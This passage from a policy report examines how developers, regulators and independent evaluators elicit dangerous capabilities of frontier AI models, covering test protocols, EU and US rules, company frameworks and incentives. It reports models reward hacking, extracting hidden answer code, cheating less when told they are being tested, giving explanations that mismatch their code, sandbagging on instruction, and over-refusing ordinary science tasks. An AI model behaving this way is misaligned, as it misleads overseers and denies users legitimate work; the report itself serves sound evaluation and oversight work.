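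OpenAI wrote these requirements for third parties, but they also suit a developer's own report. OpenAI makes them subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", and the developer often decides what is confidential. A decision-maker should therefore expect a report to list any omissions and the reasons for them.

### The UK protocol

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats elicitation as a scientific experiment. UK AISI published it on 16 July 2025, after two months of standardising practice across its teams. Researchers first establish a baseline, the model's score before they try to improve it, so that they can measure what a new prompt or tool adds. They run a small pilot study before the main experiment and guard against data leakage, in which information from the test tasks reaches the people or programs doing the tuning.

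Before drawing conclusions, researchers fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report both failed and successful attempts. AISI does this mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the failures, but the record also helps outside reviewers, who can't tell how many prompts the testers tried if a report describes only the most successful one.

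The Network's guide recommends that independent evaluators keep similar records, including which settings they tried and discarded, which version of the model they used, who was running it and whether its safeguards were on. They should also keep the full logs and label each run as debugging, development or final. The guide covers automatically graded tests and leaves agents to other documents, but notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

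A faulty installation can weaken a model without anyone noticing, so it matters who was running it. The Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, OpenAI told METR on 12 November, two days before METR sent it a preliminary report, that a bug might have affected the supposedly final version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. Only the developer could have given that warning, and without it METR might have published results from a defective model.

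Logs are useful only if somebody reads them. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 test transcripts, some dozens of pages long, and found refusals and misused tools that the final scores would have recorded only as failures.

### When the score is too high

Reading the successful runs can lower a score, just as reading the failed ones can raise it. METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting them.

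The correction also changed how the result compared with an earlier forecast. In November 2025, METR had projected that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would reach 13 hours 25 minutes in the worst case by April 2026, the month it published its GPT-5.4 figure. A time horizon of 13 hours would have put the model almost at that limit, but 6 hours put it well below. The comparison is approximate because METR had enlarged its set of tasks since the forecast.

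METR's published results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show how much such judgements can change an estimate. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible reward hacks, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those as failures cut the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also reviewed failed runs and found seven faulty tasks. Removing them raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Removing them and also counting the reward hacks as successes would have raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR considered even that figure far from concerning, so its conclusion did not depend on these choices.

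With GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to count cheating made the time horizon measurement almost useless. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust and relied instead on the general trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. A run like this fails the assigned task, but it also shows that the model can find a way into hidden code, which someone deciding about cyber risk should want to know.

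A developer whose model is close to a capability threshold could improperly disqualify successes to lower its score. METR's 2024 guidelines therefore require more evidence for removing a success than for correcting a failure. Testers who suspect that a model memorised the answer need specific evidence, such as long passages that match a known solution. A surprisingly high score is not enough. They may alter and rerun a task only if it contains a clear bug, or if a new human attempt shows that it has become significantly easier.

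How often a model cheats can also depend on what the testers tell it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a shortcut, with and without one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and in 7% with it, while its predecessor's rate barely changed. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative, but it is a good reason to publish the exact wording of prompts.

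In the same research, peralice at first thought that the automatic graders had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, because its explanations seemed sound. But the code used different numbers from those in the explanations. Reviewers therefore need to check a model's work as well as its explanation of that work.

### What an acceptable report contains

Whoever did the testing, a decision-maker should find the following in the report:

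- the claim that the test supports, and the adversary whose effort it had to match;
- the exact model version, who ran it, and whether the testers had a helpful-only version, readable reasoning and full transcripts;
- the prompts, tools and scaffold behind the final score, along with the alternatives that the testers tried and rejected;
- the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money, and whether the score was still rising at the end;
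- confirmation that the final tasks played no part in tuning;
- the number of refusals, faulty tasks, spurious failures and reward hacks, with the score before and after each correction;
- a signed statement from the testers that they know of no easy large improvement, and one from the developer that it has withheld no technique that would produce one;
- anything left out, and the name of anyone who could edit the report or block its publication.

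## What laws and company frameworks require now

No government yet requires developers to publish everything on that list. The European Union comes closest, with a code of practice that sets a standard for elicitation and has developers describe their efforts to a regulator. American state laws mostly require large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, and the federal testing scheme is voluntary. In the United States, a developer's duty to elicit capabilities therefore depends largely on the wording of its own framework.

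### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice as one way for those companies to show that they comply. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's obligations by other means. The Code's rules on testing are in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has republished.

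A company that signs must assess each of these models before putting it on the European market. The company must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, and to minimise the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. It suggests adjusting the inference budget, scaffold and tools, fine-tuning the model and refining the prompts. At a minimum, testers must match what the relevant misusers could elicit. They must also give the model scaffolds and tools equivalent to those it will have in use, including in products the developer is only considering.

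Matching the misusers means the test result, $m$, must reach $C_A$, the most that the chosen adversary could get out of the model. But the developer chooses the adversary when it writes the scenarios for each risk. If its scenarios involve only amateurs, a fairly weak test will match them. The state-of-the-art requirement still applies, but the appendix sets no token budget or stopping rule, so a regulator who thought a test too weak would have to use current practice to show it.

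Under Appendix 3.4, testers should have access, as appropriate, to the model's reasoning and internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They also need past test results, enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers to find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. METR had ten for Claude Mythos 5.1, though it may not have been acting as an evaluator under the Code.

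Appendix 3.5 requires developers to do their own tests and also bring in independent evaluators, who must get the same kinds of access, time and resources. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. Under one of two exemptions, a developer can go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

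The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or that was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, and must allow a safety margin for measurement errors. This makes sense for a minor update, but if the developer's scaffold suits the old model better than the new one, under-elicitation could hide the new model's advantage and exempt it from the outside tests most likely to reveal it.

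### Who checks a developer's compliance with the Code

The developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain how the developer elicited the model's capabilities and what access and resources its own testers and any outside evaluators had. It must also compare the risks from the fully elicited model with the risks when safeguards are in place. The developer attaches any available reports by the outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

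The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is too few to find most faults. If a broken tool spoiled one run in ten, there would be a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that none of the five samples showed it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so its ability to catch under-elicitation depends on whether it has the staff to read them. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the chapter's drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people, and warned that the existing staff were few and constantly working to urgent deadlines.

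The developer can release the model without waiting for approval. The full report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report. The interim report must justify the release, but it need not explain how the developer elicited the model's capabilities. The AI Office may not learn how good the tests were until up to three weeks after the public gets the model.

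Under the Code, a developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties, including under-elicitation. Otherwise it must strengthen its safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model. It must also update the report if new tools, more inference or further training materially changes what the model can do. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

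After release, developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These limits protect outsiders who find a capability that the pre-release tests missed.

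According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For elicitation, access to the model is probably the most useful of these powers, because the Commission could have someone else try to get a higher score from the model than the developer did.

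### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that the law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers very similar, except that Illinois requires audits. California's SB 53 (2025, AGORA database copy) came first. All three laws cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws don't cover models trained with less computation, however capable they are. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend any changes.

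Each law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

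None of these laws requires a particular standard of elicitation. They do not mention inference budgets, scaffolds or helpful-only models, and they set no minimum amount of outside testing. Besides disclosure, they require developers to comply with their published frameworks.

| Law | Framework duty begins | Independent audit | Maximum penalty for breaking the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | None | $1 million per violation |
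| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | Every year from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private lawsuits, while California lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

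The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knew of a much better scaffold and concealed it could be breaking the law, but one that never looked for a better scaffold and sincerely reported a low score would have a good defence.

New York could tighten its requirements without passing another law. Its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the office may issue regulations, potentially including further reporting requirements. The office could presumably use that power to make developers report their token budgets and elicitation methods.

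### What the companies' frameworks promise

The states enforce a company's own framework, so whether a weak test breaks the law can depend on a word like "will" or "may" in that framework. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differed considerably in how much they promised in their frameworks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was the most specific about the target. OpenAI intended its tests to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. It would use the strongest system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refused on safety grounds. It would also match the tests to the access it planned to give, for example by fine-tuning a model if it planned to release the weights. This is close to the Code's rule about misusers. OpenAI's view that one-time elicitation gives only a lower bound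 on capability implies that a score just under a threshold should not count as safely below it.

OpenAI's promise of outside testing was weaker. It would work with third parties to evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities if it decided that the release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI therefore decided whether anyone should check its work, probably after seeing its own results. If poor elicitation made those results too low, an outside test would also seem less necessary.

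Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in mid-2025, the company assumed that attackers might bypass the model's refusals or steal its weights, so it tested versions without those safeguards. It also committed to considering the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. It said it would consult outside experts while developing and carrying out its assessments, but only that it "may" consult them before the final decision. Consultation also gives outsiders a much smaller role than letting an evaluator work with the model for a month.

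Google DeepMind promised less on elicitation in its Frontier Safety Framework. It said it would "seek to" equip the model with appropriate scaffolding and other additions, so that its tests were more likely to reflect the systems people would build with the model. An enforcer would struggle to show that a developer had not sought to do this, or that its scaffolding was not appropriate.

Qualifiers have a legitimate purpose. A framework that named one scaffold and one token budget would soon be out of date, and a developer might then run an obsolete test just to comply. It would be better to keep the duty firm and revise the details, for example by promising to use the strongest scaffold the company knows of and to publish the token budget. State law allows such revisions, since developers must review their frameworks every year. It also lets them weaken a promise if they publish the change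 and a justification within 30 days, so anyone judging a past safety decision needs the version of the framework in force at the time.

The EU Code provides a common standard for comparing developers' elicitation, so the comparison depends less on each company's wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the elicitation reported by eight developers with Appendix 3.2 of the Code.

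### Whether an audit would detect under-elicitation

The Illinois law goes furthest in requiring outsiders to check a developer's work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting requirements. The auditor must have access to expertise in the safety of these models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.

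Suppose a developer commits in its framework to "appropriate elicitation" before release. Its staff test a model with an old scaffold and stop at a million tokens, while the score is still rising. They follow every internal procedure and record the result correctly. An auditor could find that the developer complied, even though a better test would have shown that the model was over a threshold.

Another developer promises to use a helpful-only model, try at least three scaffolds and continue until the score is rising by less than one point for each tenfold increase in tokens. If its staff stop at a million tokens while the score is still rising faster than that, the auditor can see from the logs that they broke the rule. The same audit detects under-elicitation in this case only because the framework contains specific requirements that the auditor can check.

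The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. That probably covers test logs, in which an experienced auditor might notice a broken tool or a large number of refusals, but the law does not mention access to the model itself. An auditor who cannot run new tests can find mistakes in the developer's attempts, but will struggle to find a capability that none of those attempts came close to eliciting. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking, which would make it harder to compare thousands of transcripts.

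The public sees a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If the auditor finds that the developer has broken its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty. None of the three state laws lets officials block a release for inadequate elicitation.

Audits could be more useful if an outside body published a detailed standard for elicitation. All three state laws require developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. If a developer adopted METR's procedure or the International Network's guide, for example, its auditor could test compliance against something much firmer than "appropriate elicitation".

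### Federal testing and the SAFE AI Act

The federal government can run its own tests, but developers take part voluntarily. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with developers. In June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that adds a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities.

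Under the executive order described in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, federal agencies must decide what level of cyber capability makes a system a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government to determine whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. Agencies had until 1 August 2026 to design the scheme, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

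Thirty days is about how long METR hoped a small, experienced team would need for a full elicitation. The government also has expertise in offensive hacking that few outside evaluators can match. But the order's benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities, and because it is classified, outsiders cannot judge whether the testers tried hard enough. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, so a developer can decline to take part without violating it. However, an export-control order in the same month showed that the government has other ways to intervene.

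The scheme also gives two of the four jobs to the director of the National Security Agency, who both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors between the developers and the agencies. These centres already do classified work and do not depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision, and Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources.

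The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would give the government a larger role in testing by placing its evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators working beside the developer's staff could see which set-ups the staff tried and abandoned, and whether the final report omitted a higher score. To detect under-elicitation that the developer had missed, they would also need the authority and computing power to run their own tests.

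## Giving the task to the developer

Developers already do most of the elicitation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company ran most of the tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 itself, and outside evaluators ran additional ones.

A developer is well placed to elicit a model's maximum capability because it controls the weights, has computing power, knows the model and can start well before release. Anthropic, for example, tests several snapshots (copies saved at different stages of training) and considers the trend across them as well as the final version's results.

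An early start matters because a model can do harm inside the company before anyone decides whether to release it. While OpenAI was still developing GPT-6 Astra, it determined that the model might reach Critical, the higher of the two capability thresholds in its framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company then encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all its tool use and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. An evaluator who received Astra two weeks before launch would have been too late to prompt any of these measures.

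A developer can also test a model without exposing it to outsiders. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that evaluators who know a model's training data can better infer which dangerous abilities it may have learned, but that sharing the data puts intellectual property and security at risk. The developer's own staff can use the data without sending it outside the company.

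Outsiders who rely on the public product may not be testing the model they meant to. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused about 35% of a set of long tasks, mistaking some science questions for requests about cyberattacks or biology. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over partway through those tasks. Anthropic's staff can avoid this problem by switching such safeguards off.

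### How much the developer's training adds

In 2024, METR measured how much a developer's work improves a model, using versions of GPT-4 that are now several generations old. It gave agents 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or answering hard science questions, with up to 500,000 tokens for each. In the same simple scaffold, the raw model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, scored 5%, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 30%. The gain was 26 percentage points when calculated from unrounded scores, about as much as METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

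METR then tried to improve the agent from outside. It rewrote the prompts, added tools and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight actions at each step. The score rose another 8 points, to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two open-source agents using the same model did noticeably worse than METR's simple one, so an outsider can easily lower a score by accident.

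The experiment is a good argument for having the developer do the first and largest part of the work, since only the developer could do the training that mattered most. It is weaker evidence that outsiders have little to add, because METR tried a limited set of techniques and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service. The Naptime scaffold, which greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's performance on buffer overflows, also came from outside OpenAI.

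METR's tasks were mostly harmless and similar to what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to do for customers. METR thought more dangerous abilities might be less like anything OpenAI had tried to improve, which would leave more for testers to find. A developer's ordinary training elicits the abilities customers want, so someone has to make a separate effort to elicit the rest.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

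OpenAI made such an effort in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b for anyone to retrain.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They first removed the model's refusals, then trained one version in biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another on hacking exercises, keeping the hardest for the final test.

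Overall, both versions fell short of OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High, the lower of its two thresholds. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3. Most of its improvement came from ending the refusals and adding the browser. The hacking version barely improved, and none of the additional methods the researchers tried gained more than four points.

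OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then released the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data was fairly small and lacked, for example, real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were basic, and other researchers had got better results from scaffolds that divide the work among several agents. Further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out might also have helped.

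On the hacking tasks, the model misunderstood time limits, mishandled tools and gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues saw these as weaknesses in general ability, which training in cybersecurity would not fix. Under METR's procedure, at least the tool errors would count as possible spurious failures, which suggests another possible gap.

### What the outside reviewers changed

The training needed so many resources that OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. One reviewer, METR (2025), read an early draft, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on another model, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR had marked six of the 17 as urgent, and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those and partly addressed the sixth.

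Some of the changes the reviewers prompted directly improved the elicitation, and they came while the experiment could still affect the release. OpenAI added training material closer to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, and reported how the model did with only its refusals removed. It also fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance.

OpenAI only partly met one of METR's requests, which was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that takes into account test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

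This omission matters because the reassuring result depends on the comparison with o3. METR noted that o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Readers can see that the retrained gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but they can't tell how close o3 was to the threshold.

OpenAI also limited the review. It accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was wise. METR's nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the text. METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

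### What the developer gains and loses by trying harder

Even a developer with the best means of finding a dangerous capability can have a financial reason not to look very hard. It must delay the product or pay for safeguards if it finds one, while most of the harm from a missed capability falls on other people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) makes a similar point in its case for outside review, arguing that developers design their own tests and decide what to disclose, so they have an incentive to test leniently or under-report alarming results.

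An invented example shows how far a developer's interests can diverge from society's. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, which the planned tests would detect 60% of the time. For another $1 million, the developer could raise that to 80%. Detection would cost the developer $200 million in delay. An undetected capability would have a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear $2 billion.

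Let $p$ be the chance that the capability is present, $\Delta$ the increase in the chance of detecting it, $D$ the cost of delay, $h$ the chance that an undetected capability causes harm, $L$ the loss if it does and $k$ the cost of the extra effort. The expected gain from trying harder is

$$G = p\,\Delta\,(hL - D) - k.$$

The extra effort has a 5% chance ($0.25 \times 0.2$) of finding something that the planned tests would have missed. In millions of dollars, the developer's expected gain is

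$$0.05 \times (0.02 \times 2{,}000 - 200) - 1 = -9,$$

and society's is

$$0.05 \times (0.02 \times 50{,}000 - 200) - 1 = 39.$$

The developer loses $9 million on average by doing something that would benefit society by $39 million. It would break even if it bore $11 billion of the harm instead of $2 billion.

The cost of testing hardly affects this result. If someone else paid the $1 million, the developer would still need to bear $10 billion of the harm to break even. Free computing power would therefore do little for a developer in this position, although it could be decisive for an outside evaluator.

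The cost of delay matters much more. If the developer had safeguards ready and detection cost it only $20 million, it would break even while bearing the original $2 billion. A developer with safeguards in place has much less to gain from a low score. Anthropic, for example, already has the relevant safeguards for known chemical and biological weapons, so it treats its strongest models as having crossed that threshold without waiting for proof.

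The example assumes that detection prevents the harm entirely and that the developer cares only about money. It also counts the whole delay as a loss to society, although rivals would probably make some of the lost sales. Changing the numbers can reverse the result, but the two calculations will differ whenever the developer pays for the delay and other people bear most of the harm.

### Whether other incentives reach dangerous skills

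Developers also have reasons to seek high scores, most obviously that high scores help sell models. In cybersecurity, this motive clearly extends to a dangerous skill. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the model's 100% score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, beside its mathematics results. OpenAI also presented the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws as a help to defenders. Anthropic sells a similar ability in Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan customers' code for vulnerabilities.

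OpenAI also declared that Astra had reached Critical, although this meant adding stronger safeguards and, by its own account, using significant computing power for monitoring, so developers do not always avoid bad news. But OpenAI could still release the model, which made the finding a much smaller setback than a long delay would have been.

Few customers will pay for a model that can help make a known pathogen or hide sabotage from its supervisors. A developer may still discover part of such a skill while improving a legitimate one, because a model that is good at designing proteins may also be more useful to someone making a weapon. But there is no commercial market for help with the final steps of an attack, so the developer has to elicit that ability deliberately.

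Developers sometimes publish unflattering results about skills that customers don't pay for. OpenAI disclosed that Astra could underperform on tests undetected when told to. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing side tasks unnoticed. It also tested how well a helpful-only version could run influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range associated with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared saturated, meaning it was too easy to distinguish strong models from one another.

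The second reason is fair, since simulated people may be easier to persuade than real ones. The first is instead a reason to make the test harder before dismissing the result.

Liability helps only if a court can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can pay. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits in which plaintiffs blame chatbots for users' suicides. Those cases usually leave a record of the user's conversations with one company's product, but an attacker who uses downloaded weights may leave the developer no record. Many companies also could not pay $11 billion, and once a loss is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one does not deter it more.

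Fines for weak testing avoid this problem because they do not depend on a disaster. In the example, a guaranteed fine of $1 million, the most that the three state laws allow for a first violation, would still leave the developer $8 million better off if it skipped the extra effort. The EU's maximum is much higher, at 3% of annual turnover. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that is $300 million, and a 3% chance of paying it would cancel the $9 million gain from skipping the effort. The fine can have this effect only if the regulator can recognise a weak test.

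A developer's reputation also depends on what outsiders can see, and to them a company that elicits poorly but is lucky looks the same as one that elicits well. A visibly powerful model can even cause trouble for its developer. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. Other developers could conclude that they should prepare better safeguards, or that they should be careful about how much capability they report.

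People inside the company can push for harder tests because they think it is right, but they need some power to insist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve companies' published frameworks for arrangements that could provide this power. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure written commitments, so actual practice may be better. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that reviewed the gpt-oss tests.

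### What developers disclose about their elicitation

The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in 2025 and found descriptions of elicitation from only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It recorded "Not Mentioned" for the other five. By July 2026, Meta had published a detailed account and xAI a very limited one. The institute had also added Mistral to the comparison, and Mistral had published nothing on elicitation.

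| Developer | Elicitation reported in 2025 | Elicitation reported by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Longer reasoning, repeated attempts, scaffolds, tools, prompts revised after failures, helpful-only models | Longer reasoning, repeated attempts, scaffolds, tools, helpful-only models |
| OpenAI | Repeated attempts and tools; other techniques "where relevant" | Repeated attempts, scaffolds, tools, versions with fewer refusals for outside researchers |
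| Google DeepMind | Repeated attempts, scaffolds, tools, prompting | Longer reasoning, scaffolds, tools, prompting over several turns |
| Meta | Nothing | Repeated attempts, scaffolds, tools, context management, helpful-only models |
| xAI | Nothing | Versions without safeguards |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mistral | Not in the comparison | Nothing |

Companies that disclose their methods vary in how much detail they give. In 2025, OpenAI said it had used helpful-only training, scaffolds and prompting where relevant, but did not specify which it had used for each test. Meta later reported giving its model, Muse Spark, between 1 and 30 attempts at each task on one hacking benchmark, with up to 100 submitted answers. It ran some sensitive chemical and biological tests without external tools and treated those scores as a lower bound. It still placed Muse Spark in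 its high-risk category for those fields before safeguards, which suggests that fuller testing and disclosure do not always produce results that suit the developer.

A blank entry doesn't prove that a company did no elicitation. The Institute relied mainly on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. It says that poor transparency can be hard to distinguish from poor practice. But someone making a safety decision cannot rely on work that the developer may have done but never described. Missing information is most serious when a developer publishes its model's weights, as DeepSeek does, because it cannot take them back.

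The comparison also shows that few companies test whether a model helps real people do harm. The Institute found no controlled trial of this kind for any of the nine flagship models it examined, although Anthropic had run some for an earlier model. Anthropic says it may omit such costly work for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. That is reasonable if the developer has recently run the full test on another of its models that is at least as capable.

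Anthropic's September system card for Mythos 5.1 gives readers enough detail to question its conclusions. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel biological weapon. In a harmless version of the problem, teams of biologists and AI experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the teams of generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell their work apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

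Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold. It cited the model's lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor sense of its own accuracy and errors that only experts would catch. But the biologists and other human testers had generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of these weaknesses might be worse in that version. Anthropic could therefore have placed the model below the threshold partly because of faults in the version tested.

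Anthropic said it had seen some of the same problems in the ordinary version and was working on a fix. It also applied the stricter biological safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5, which makes a mistake about the threshold less dangerous. An outsider could test the explanation by giving the same tasks to a better helpful-only model, but only Anthropic can supply one.

Few outsiders have been able to make such checks. For the nine flagship models, the Institute found no mention of any developer commissioning outside experts to verify its dangerous-capability tests and judge their quality. The Institute considered only one model per company, so this finding doesn't cover the gpt-oss review or METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports.

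## Giving the task to independent evaluators

An independent evaluator has no product launch to delay, so it loses nothing by finding a dangerous capability. An alarming result may even bring it attention and donations. But evaluators usually have less time, less computing power and less knowledge of the model than the developer, and they mostly work on terms the developer sets.

### What outsiders add

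The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, expects outside assessments to build confidence in safety claims, supplement developers' expertise and add "methodological independence". Different methods matter most for elicitation, because a second team will probably try set-ups that the first did not. If the developer's best success rate on a task is $m_D$ and the evaluator's is $m_E$, the two efforts together show that

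$$C \ge \max(m_D, m_E).$$

Whoever makes the safety decision should use the higher of the developer's and the outside evaluator's scores, after reviewers have removed any successes that came from cheating. A lower outside score is no reason to discount the developer's, since the evaluator may have had a worse scaffold. An evaluator who only reruns the developer's prompts and tools can catch mistakes but will rarely raise the score.

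Developers also learn about elicitation from outsiders. OpenAI cited UK AISI's cyber range tests to show evaluators how much the budget matters. It also gives evaluators specific guidance on getting the most out of its models. This helps them catch up, but evaluators who rely on it entirely will miss whatever OpenAI has missed.

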